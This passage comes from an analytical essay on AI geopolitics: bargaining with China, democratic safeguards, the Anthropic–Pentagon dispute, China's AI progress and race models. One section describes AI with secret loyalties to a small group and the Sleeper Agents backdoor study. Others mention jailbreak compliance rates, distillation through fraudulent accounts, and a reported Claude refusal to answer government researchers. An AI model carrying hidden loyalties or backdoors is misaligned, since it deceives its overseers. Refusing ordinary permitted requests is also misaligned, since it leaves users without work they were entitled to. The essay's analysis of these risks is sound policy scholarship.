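If both conditions held, ordinary Chinese people would find the offer hard to refuse. But the party leadership would decide, and because the plan is public, it would know that the coalition offering medicines and economic growth intended to use the same technology to end its rule. Corr suggests that the benefits might be so great that autocracies would lift censorship voluntarily. Leaders seem more likely to do that if they expect to survive free elections than if they expect to go to prison.

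A simple calculation shows what the leadership has to weigh. Suppose it values catching up in AI at 1 and ending up isolated and defeated at 0. It values the coalition's bargain at *b*, and thinks there is a probability *r* that the coalition would keep its promises. A broken promise is worth 0. If the leadership thinks it has a probability *q* of catching up without a deal, it should accept only if

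*r* × *b* > *q*.

If the bargain is worth half as much as catching up and the chance of catching up is 40 per cent, China's leadership should accept only when it is more than 80 per cent sure that the coalition will keep its word. If the coalition's lead grows until that chance falls to 10 per cent, the leadership needs to be only a little more than 20 per cent sure. A larger lead therefore makes a deal more attractive, as Amodei and Aschenbrenner expect. But it also gives the coalition less reason to keep its promises, because a weaker China could do less to punish it for breaking them. The best time for an agreement may be when China doubts that it can catch up but can still do enough damage to be worth bargaining with.

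The United States tried to use an early lead in this way in 1946, when it alone had the atomic bomb. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb in 1949. It had spies inside the American programme and good reason to think it would catch up, so *q* in the calculation was high. Aschenbrenner's concern with theft therefore matters to the bargain as well as to the lead. China could also try to stop a growing lead by sabotage or by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Aschenbrenner wants to make his offer partly to avoid such a last attempt.

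His guarantee of non-interference would raise *b* greatly, since the party could stay in power. It would also leave China open to a permanent dictatorship, which is half of the danger the strategy is meant to prevent. In his terms of June 2026, Amodei tries to avoid this choice by letting a regime join if it gives up AI-powered repression. But the coalition would have to inspect the computers of the Chinese police and security services, and few governments of any kind would allow that.

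The coalition could make its offer more credible by giving some benefits early and in a form it couldn't take back. A country that has the formula and equipment to make a new drug can keep making it after a dispute with the coalition, whereas a country that rents AI from an American datacentre can lose access overnight. That control makes rented AI safer for the coalition, and Anthropic writes of "locking in trusted American infrastructure" abroad. Altman's open-source models would be more reliable for the countries receiving them, but China could download them too, and users can remove their safeguards.

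Promises also have to outlast the government that makes them. In 2015 the United States agreed to lift sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme. Three years later a new president withdrew, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Chinese leaders would want to know why an agreement on AI would last longer. A treaty ratified by the Senate would help, as would a role for allies in deciding whether China had broken the terms, but none of the three writers proposes either. Private companies would also own most of the AI, so the coalition's governments would have to buy the benefits they promised or compel the companies to provide them.

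## Can democracies be trusted with the same tools?

The entente strategy works only if the democracies that win a decisive advantage remain democracies for as long as they hold it. If the leading member became autocratic, the coalition would have created the danger it set out to prevent, and no outside power could easily reverse that. Aschenbrenner is fairly confident about the United States. In *Situational Awareness* he prefers a government project to a private one, partly because courts, elected officials and a military chain of command have kept nuclear weapons under control for decades, and nothing comparable restrains the head of a company. Amodei is less confident and has written more about what could go wrong.

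### Amodei's ranking and red lines

Amodei ranks democracies second, after the CCP, among the actors who might use AI to seize power. He considers each actor's access to AI, its starting political power, and any history of repression.

Democracies normally have rules against turning soldiers and spies on their own citizens. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment restricts searches and the Posse Comitatus Act restricts the use of the army as police. Amodei worries that governments could get around such rules because AI tools need so few people to operate them. He says some of these rules are already eroding in some democracies, but doesn't say which. He compares an armed democracy to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it.

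Amodei ranks AI companies only fourth among the actors he worries about because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. But a company could still use its products to brainwash its customers, so he suggests that companies publicly commit not to do this or to stockpile military hardware privately.

Amodei's rule for democracies is to use AI for national defence in all ways except those "which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". The rule is hard to apply because democracies and autocracies both spy and fly drones. He treats mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home as red lines, but doesn't think existing law is enough to prevent the surveillance. The American government could probably record every conversation in a public place without violating the constitution, and then use AI to search the recordings for disloyalty.

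Amodei does not rule out autonomous weapons or AI strategists for democracies, because they may need both to defend themselves. He worries most about having too few "fingers on the button", which could let a handful of people run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

### Four proposals for the law

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei made four proposals:

- Autonomous weapons, and the systems that direct them, should answer to courts, legislation and senior commanders. Judges or a legal panel might hold an off switch, or developers might train the weapons to seek out and obey lawful oversight.
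- Neither the army nor the police should use fully autonomous weapons at home.
- The government should no longer be able to buy Americans' personal data from companies and analyse it in bulk.
- Anyone facing adverse government action, such as a regulatory case, should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

The proposal on data is the closest to ordinary politics. The Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant to get a suspect's location history from a phone company, but agencies have bought similar data from brokers. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop this, but the Senate never voted on it. The right to AI advice would help a small business in a dispute with the tax authorities, but not people who didn't know that the government was watching them.

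The rule about command matters most if a president tries to stay in office illegally. An off switch works only if the technicians obey the judge, and a president who ignored the courts could order them to disconnect it. A weapon that refused unlawful orders would be harder to get around. But somebody would have to decide during training what counts as lawful authority, and the weapon might have to apply that definition within minutes, even in cases that lawyers would argue about for months.

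### How a few people could seize a democracy

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain that people plotting a coup in a democracy, like dictators, would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials if AI replaced them. The paper describes three things that would make such a coup easier.

One danger is AI that is openly loyal to a leader. A president might order the armed forces to deploy systems that follow his instructions above all others, arguing that a dangerous world requires faster command. If he later gave an illegal order, the people who could have refused it would no longer be in the chain of command.

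Another risk is secret loyalty. A few people at an AI company could train a model to serve them while appearing to serve everyone. If that model then helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and the government might deploy it throughout the armed forces without knowing whom it served. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, which is some evidence that hidden behaviour can survive such training. But lasting loyalty to a person would be much more complicated than reacting to a date, so the experiment supports only part of this scenario.

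The third danger is exclusive access. A small group with sole use of the best AI could set millions of copies to work on hacking, weapons design and political strategy before anyone outside knew the system existed. The group might help an elected leader weaken the courts and the press over several years, without any single event that people could identify as a coup.

The report analyzes what could happen, and no existing AI could replace an army. Anyone attempting such a coup would also have to trust the AI, which is no easier for an American general than for a foreign dictator. But the mechanism raises a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan for a single secure government project, which would help keep secrets from China but would also give a small group exclusive access and leave few outsiders able to check the models for hidden loyalties. Davidson and colleagues recommend such checks and want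 governments to buy military AI from several suppliers.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute about limits on government use of AI began while these arguments were still mostly theoretical. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. That September, the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for all lawful uses. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, citing the company's later court petition, reports that Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

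Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February 2026 that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, the Maryland radio station WFMD reported. The disagreement was mainly about who should set the limits. Amodei accepted that the military must make operational decisions, but wanted these two broad areas of use excluded. A promise to stay within the law would not have satisfied him because, he argued, the law already permits the recording of every public conversation. He objected to autonomous weapons on the more practical ground that current AI isn't reliable enough for them.

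The government went well beyond ending a contract. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products permanently and banned defence contractors from any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. They also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts. Governments have normally kept that label for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries.

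OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. It accepted all lawful uses but said the contract ruled out domestic mass surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, with existing laws and policies as the standard. OpenAI would keep control of its safeguards. A few days later, Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added a clearer ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans. The two companies' limits looked similar on paper, but OpenAI's depended more on the government's view of what the law allowed.

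By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). By September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

### Two courts, two answers

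The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and struck them down in August. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements. She also called the record justifying the measures "slim".

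The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. In April it declined to suspend the second label, giving more weight to military needs in wartime than to one company's losses, as Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reported. On 25 September it upheld the label by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in Washington covers "any person". The majority therefore thought Anthropic could be a risk without meaning any harm. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions. The dissenting judge thought the law in the Washington case also required malicious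 intent.

The majority's reasoning could work against one of Amodei's June proposals, that developers train autonomous weapons to obey lawful oversight instead of blindly following orders. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the evidence included an occasion when Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at a government agency, and that the Pentagon feared people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The court found that fear reasonable and accepted that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery. A defence secretary could use the same reasoning to exclude a supplier that trained weapons as Amodei proposes, unless Congress made such training compulsory.

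Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could cover every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it. The Washington label remains in force. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), notes that the government needed to win only one of the two cases to put contractors who rely on Claude at risk.

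Several democratic checks worked in this dispute. A company publicly refused the government, and a judge ruled against the president within a month. But the refusal did little to limit the government, because other companies were ready to supply it. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the military used Claude in the Iran war even after talks had collapsed. Unlike a contract with one company, a law would bind every supplier.

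The Pentagon also has a democratic case. Voters didn't elect Amodei, and an army can't easily plan around a supplier that may object in the middle of a war. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, argues that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but should not keep control over lawful military uses of a product the military depends on. Amodei also thinks that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI. These are good arguments for letting Congress decide, but weaker ones for banning contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

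### Who counts as a democracy?

The coalition's founders would have to decide which countries qualify, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) is an early test. In May 2025 OpenAI started a programme called OpenAI for Countries, which offered to help governments build on "democratic AI rails". Its first project was a one-gigawatt datacentre in Abu Dhabi, built with the Emirati company G42. The UAE has hereditary rulers and no political parties, so the project could be democratic only in the sense that the technology came from a democracy.

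There are still reasons to build datacentres in the UAE, which has money and energy and might otherwise turn to China. Amodei accepts in a footnote that datacentres in such countries could help democracies to compete, especially if companies from democracies control them. But he advises caution about very large ones where the rule of law is weak, because the government could seize the building and use the AI inside it. Even if the company withdrew its engineers and software updates, the government would still have the chips.

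Amodei has compromised too. In July 2025 WIRED published a memo in which he told employees that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich "dictators" and that he wasn't happy about it, but wrote that it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested that September, and the Emirati fund MGX followed in February 2026. Amodei distinguishes between taking a government's money and putting powerful computers on its territory, which is reasonable, since a small shareholder can't seize a model. But a large shareholder can still expect the company to listen to it. Anthropic had argued that it needed the money to keep up with its competitors, and it can make the same argument next time.

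The United States is a harder case than the UAE, because the coalition can't exist without it. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, rates countries using the judgements of thousands of experts. It calls a country with free and fair multiparty elections an electoral democracy, and a liberal democracy if courts, the legislature and civil liberties also constrain its leaders. Those same constraints would have to stop a president from misusing powerful AI. In its 2026 report, V-Dem moved the United States from the liberal to the electoral category for the first time in over 50 years. Expert ratings are partly subjective, and Andrew Little and Anne Meng, in "Measuring Democratic Backsliding" (2024), found little sign of a worldwide decline in more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections. But their data end before Trump's second term.

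If the coalition admitted only countries that V-Dem rates as liberal democracies, it would exclude the United States, which is supposed to lead it. A requirement for free elections would admit the United States and exclude the UAE. Amodei's test is whether members have safeguards against AI-powered repression. The United States would have failed that test when he wrote, since he was proposing the safeguards because American law lacked them. An autocrat could also adopt the safeguards to join and then repeal them whenever he liked.

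### Unchecked power or safer holders?

One conclusion is that the danger is unchecked power, whoever holds it. Amodei's safeguards mostly protect a democracy's own citizens. Anthropic's contract would have barred mass surveillance of Americans, and his June ban covers autonomous weapons used at home. People in other countries can't vote in American elections and have few rights in American courts, so a coalition with a decisive advantage would face few checks on how it treated them, even if it stayed perfectly democratic.

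The other conclusion is that imperfect democracies are still much safer than autocracies. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the stock-market listing of the financial company Ant Group, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticized them in a speech. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 while it was suing the Pentagon, and investors valued it at almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker. The Chinese regulators also had financial reasons for stopping Ant, but it's hard to imagine a Chinese AI company suing the army and winning even once.

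A democracy can be safer than an autocracy today and still be a bad place to put a permanent advantage. Suppose the strategy lowers the chance that an existing autocracy gains a decisive advantage by *B*, and raises the chance that the United States gains one by *A*. Let *c* be the chance that the United States would become an autocracy while it held the advantage. The strategy then makes an autocracy with a decisive advantage less likely only if

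*c* × *A* < *B*.

If *B* is 10 percentage points and *A* is 40, to use invented numbers, *c* must be below 25 per cent. Whether it is depends on how long the advantage lasts. If the risk of American democracy failing were 1 per cent a year, *c* would be about 5 per cent over five years and would pass 25 per cent after 29 years. It would then be reasonable to seek a short lead, used to make AI safe and negotiate limits on everyone, but not Amodei's "eternal 1991". The annual risk might also rise once a government had AI that could replace its soldiers.

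However, a government doesn't need a lead over other countries to repress its own people, whether in the United States or in China. Slowing down or giving up the lead would therefore do little to protect Americans from their own government, but laws on surveillance and autonomous weapons could. The risk to people in other countries depends largely on whether the United States holds the advantage alone. If allies used the coalition's shared chips to build powerful AI of their own, they could resist a United States that had stopped being a democracy, but American leaders would have to accept allies strong enough to refuse their demands.

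## Is China racing, and how close is it?

The case for reaching superintelligence before China depends on whether the Chinese government would try to get there first and whether it could. These are separate questions, because a country can race hard and still be far behind, or be a few months behind the leader while its government mostly wants to use AI to improve its factories.

### What the Chinese government wants

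In Situational Awareness (2024), Aschenbrenner told readers to assume there would be a "full-throated Chinese AGI effort". This was a forecast, since he thought the CCP had not yet recognised the importance of AGI and would do so as AI revenues and datacentres grew. He allowed that the party might instead see AI as a threat and stifle it with regulation, but he wouldn't count on that.

Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that the CCP is highly motivated to make China the leading AI power and has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. Chinese military strategists hope AI will help them overtake the US armed forces, and the army already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. This is good evidence that Beijing wants a lot of AI, including for war, but much weaker evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence before anyone else.

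Official Chinese documents focus mostly on goals other than AGI. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030, which started American talk of a race. But the AI+ Initiative, the government's fullest statement of its AI strategy, concerns the use of AI across industry and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In the Five-Year Plan released in March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for AGI. Its planning commission has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity.

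Many China specialists therefore think the government's main aim is diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, thinks diffusion suits a country with strong industry but fewer advanced chips and less capital. If she is right, the strategy is partly a response to those shortages and might change if China suddenly got more chips.

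Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, makes the strongest version of the case in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025). He concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). He also fears the story could come true, because Chinese leaders who believe the United States is racing for a decisive advantage may feel they have to race too. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar critique, that the real race to AGI is between mostly American companies.

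These sceptics are a smaller group than the number of their publications suggests. The Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who quote him in 2026, had already doubted in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that a race was under way. The specialists on Chinese policy provide better evidence, because they reach a similar view from the government's documents and behaviour.

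Some Chinese companies want AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said so, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Alibaba pledged 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, for AI and cloud computing over three years, and the state-owned Bank of China has announced a trillion yuan of investment. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion Microsoft alone has put into OpenAI, but Zhipu is small by Chinese standards. American companies are still spending far more, and much of the Chinese money will pay for ordinary business uses of AI.

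### Evidence that would settle it

China's spending on chips and military AI is consistent with both a race and a policy of diffusion. Stronger evidence of a race would be the government taking scarce chips from profitable companies and giving them to one project. A serious state effort to build AGI would need to centralise computing power in this way, and Transformer reports no concerted move to do so.

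Secrecy would be another sign. A government that believed its companies were close to a decisive weapon would hardly let them give away their best models, as many Chinese companies have done. Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves, though they may simply want to charge for them. Reuters reported in 2025 that China had, for security reasons, told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. Rendall and colleagues still see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

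The public evidence supports the specialists' view that China is focused on diffusion. It can't rule out a secret programme, although a large one would need datacentres and power stations that satellites could see. A government can also change its aims much faster than it can build a chip industry, so an American strategist who accepts this view still has reason to ask how quickly China could catch up.

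### The gap between the models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it estimated that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. Its earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points, so the gap had widened slightly.

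"Open" is only a rough stand-in for "Chinese", because OpenAI and Google also publish open models and Alibaba keeps some of its own closed. But scores for individual models show a similar pattern. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi, scored 158.2. These scores have wide uncertainty ranges, and Epoch's range for Kimi (148 to 159) overlaps with its range for GPT-5.5 (155 to 166).

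Other estimates differ for several reasons:

- **They measure different distances.** yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, looked up when a closed model first matched each open one on another index. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51, equal to an American model released 3.4 months earlier. But the best American model by then scored 60, and the method can't show how long China will take to reach that.
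- **Companies can prepare for public tests.** *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Part of that difference may come from the outside companies that host Chinese models for private tests, since some of them may run the models badly.
- **The gap varies by skill.** Open models trail by about seven months at reasoning from photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones in September 2025. It found the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more.
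- **American companies don't release everything.** Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners in April 2026, so comparisons of publicly available models can miss part of the American lead.

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four to eight months, which still looks reasonable for mid-2026. Newer Chinese models may have done better in practical use. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's commercial success. By contrast, they thought hardly anyone had done valuable work with the DeepSeek model that alarmed investors in January 2025.

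A lead of four to eight months is shorter than the 12 to 24 months Anthropic wants by 2028 and much shorter than the two years Aschenbrenner thought would leave time for safety.

### The effect of export controls

Chinese companies are much further behind in computing power than in the quality of their models. Anthropic cites an analysis that found Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The figures match those that Chris McGuire, a former American official, published at the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, which he based on the two companies' plans for future chips. They compare only Huawei's output with Nvidia's, and leave out China's other chipmakers, the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, and the chips that Chinese companies import, smuggle or rent.

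Anthropic also writes, citing only "one study", that the United States could have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. The estimate assumes that Washington tightens its controls. The national total is also a poor guide to how much computing power a single project would have. If five American companies shared 11 units equally, each would have 2.2, while a Chinese government that pooled everything would have 1. Pooling would therefore be both the clearest sign that China is racing and its quickest way to become competitive.

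An elevenfold advantage in computing power may not guarantee a long lead. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with roughly an eleventh of the computing power used for GPT-5, yet Kimi scored within 2 points of it less than six months later. If capability depended only on computing power and the leader's training runs grew fourfold each year, the follower would be log 11 / log 4 = 1.73 years behind, or about 21 months. The GPT-5 estimate is speculative, but the comparison suggests that followers can stay close with much less computing power. They can learn from published research and from the leader's products, which is why an article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, calls AI knowledge "leaky".

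This doesn't mean the controls have failed, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be without them. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the controls have made AI development in China more expensive and less certain since October 2022. IT Brief New Zealand quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as complaining that the problem was never money but "bans on shipments of advanced chips". According to Anthropic, an executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of access to restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Chinese executives have some reason to exaggerate because they want to buy the chips, but by complaining they also admit weakness to investors.

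Anthropic's argument is hard to test. Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful" and attributes the small gap between the models to loopholes, so it could cite a large gap as evidence that controls work and a small one as a reason for the government to tighten them. A better test would be whether Chinese models fall further behind as the gap in computing power grows. Epoch's estimate of the lag has risen from three months to four, which suggests that they do, but the increase is too small to prove much.

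American policy on chip exports has been inconsistent. In July 2025 the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China (Phenomenal World, *Great Power Antinomies*, 2025), and it later allowed sales of the much more powerful H200 under certain conditions. Nvidia, which would earn money from those sales, has called export controls "misguided". David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China a reason to make its own. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in tighter controls, replies that Beijing was spending heavily on a domestic chip industry years before the controls began. That is true, but the controls could still have made Chinese companies more willing to buy domestic chips.

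### Smuggling and distillation

In one case that Anthropic cites, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced American chips to China. American officials and journalists have also reported that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips. If these allegations are correct, large numbers of advanced chips have reached China despite the export controls, and estimates based on Chinese chip production understate how many chips Chinese companies can use.

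Distillation also saves computing power. The copier opens many accounts with a rival, asks the rival's model a large number of carefully chosen questions, and trains its own model on the answers. The copier never sees the rival model's weights, which are the numbers that store what that model has learned. It also still needs a capable model of its own to train.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed only about 150,000 of these to DeepSeek. The figures come from the company that says it was copied, and they don't show how much the answers improved the Chinese models. Anthropic also cites Chinese sources, including an article in a state-owned publication that called distillation a "back door" the country's laboratories depend on.

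Distillation helps a follower more than a would-be leader, because a company can't copy answers from a model that doesn't exist yet. If Chinese companies relied heavily on distillation, China would be a close second for as long as American companies kept selling access to their best models. To get ahead, Chinese companies would need something else, such as more chips or better research. Distillation may also help explain why the gap looks larger on private tests, if a copied model does well on familiar questions and worse on new ones.

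### Aschenbrenner's forecasts after two years

Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay contains several forecasts about how China would compete:

| Forecast of June 2024 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| China has a reasonable chance of making good enough AI chips at large scale within a few years | Huawei's planned output is a few per cent of Nvidia's |
| Electricity will limit the largest computing clusters more than chips, and China can outbuild the US | China has plenty of cheap energy, but its AI executives name chips as a main constraint |
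| China will steal the key algorithms, or a finished model, unless American laboratories improve security | American companies report large-scale copying of their models' answers |
| The CCP will wake up to AGI and make extraordinary efforts to compete | Heavy spending, but no sign of a single national project |

Aschenbrenner was right that China would remain competitive when many Americans had dismissed it, but he was mostly wrong about how. He expected Chinese chips and power stations to matter more than they have, and he didn't foresee how well Chinese companies would do with little computing power. He also thought that if China didn't steal American algorithms, they might give the US an advantage equivalent to a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, which is hard to reconcile with the performance of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Some of his forecasts could still come true, since he gave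 China "a few years" to produce enough chips.

There is better evidence that China can follow the United States to superintelligence than that it is trying to get there first. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that if American laboratories built superintelligence, Chinese ones could probably follow closely, much as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb. The American lead would then be decisive only if superintelligence could overpower a rival in the few months before China had it too.

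## Does fear of autocratic victory justify a race?

In this debate, racing means developing AI as fast as possible to beat a rival, even if that makes it somewhat less safe. Fear of an autocratic victory might justify a race, excuse an unjustified one, or simply make voters more likely to support one. The philosopher J. L. Austin separated justifications from excuses in "A Plea for Excuses" (1956). Someone who justifies an act claims that it was right, while someone who excuses it admits that it was wrong but denies full responsibility. A president who raced because his advisers had honestly misread China's intentions might have an excuse but no justification.

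### A lead as time for safety

Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both want democracies to get far enough ahead to be careful when the technology becomes most dangerous. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls this the ability to "cash in" parts of the lead. He thinks a two-year lead would allow a six-month pause, while a two-month lead would not. The leader could also move much of its computing power from capabilities to alignment research.

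Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months for similar reasons. It argues that if Chinese companies were close behind, American ones would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate. It also thinks Chinese companies are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. CAISI found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a trick for getting round safeguards), compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures suggest that it matters who is ahead, but the second measures misuse by people, not loss of control, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were an American company's.

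Hurrying doesn't create extra time by itself. If the United States were on course to reach superintelligence in four years and China in four and a half, the United States could wait six months before China overtook it. If it hurried and could finish in three, it could wait 18 months, but China would still arrive in four and a half years. The United States would have moved a year of caution from the beginning to the end, and would lose that year if it then decided not to wait. Only slowing China down would postpone the deadline, which supports Amodei's preference for export controls over American speed.

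A year of slowdown may still be more useful late in AI development than early. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the alignment of that era's models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But hurrying until then could also help China advance sooner, because Chinese companies learn from American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind the US, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work so closely.

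### A model of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple mathematical model of the dilemma in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

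Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety is

*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1,

where Δ is the leader's advantage in capability. With a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3 at full enmity and 0.6 at half enmity.

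The formula comes from the follower's choice. At half enmity, a follower facing a leader with a safety of 0.6 could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, which would give it about a 0.3 chance of a success worth 1. Letting the leader win would give it a 0.6 chance of an outcome worth 0.5, which is also worth 0.3 on average, so the follower gains nothing by cutting its safety. If the leader took any more precautions, overtaking would become worthwhile, so the leader stays at 0.6.

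The model doesn't measure leads in months, but it's easy to convert them. If complete safety would delay a project by 12 months, the formula gives:

| Lead | Leader's safety at full enmity | Leader's safety at half enmity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 6 months | 0.50 | 1 |
| 12 months or more | 1 | 1 |

A larger lead makes the leader safer, as Aschenbrenner and Anthropic argue, but greater enmity, meaning dread of the rival's victory, makes the leader less safe, as their critics argue. Halving enmity helps as much as doubling the lead. If a strategy lengthens the lead from 0.3 to 0.45 but also raises enmity from 0.5 to 1, safety (the lead divided by enmity) falls from 0.6 to 0.45.

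Armstrong and his colleagues give every team the same level of enmity, but a trailing team's own enmity tempts it to overtake the leader. China's fear of an American victory therefore matters too, not only American fear of a Chinese one. A coalition that publicly hopes for an "eternal 1991" gives Chinese leaders good reason to fear an American victory. Aschenbrenner's promise not to interfere in China's affairs could reduce that fear, but he would make it only once the United States was sure to win, too late to make the race safer.

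More teams and more information usually increase the danger. When capabilities vary as widely as precautions and enmity is at its maximum, the chance of disaster is two in three for two teams that know each other's capabilities, and five in six for five such teams. It is one in two for two teams that know nobody's capabilities, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

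The model leaves out a lot. Its teams choose their precautions once and can't punish each other or sign a treaty, although the paper mentions agreements as a possible solution. It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, but a careless company may lose weeks fixing damage caused by its own AI.

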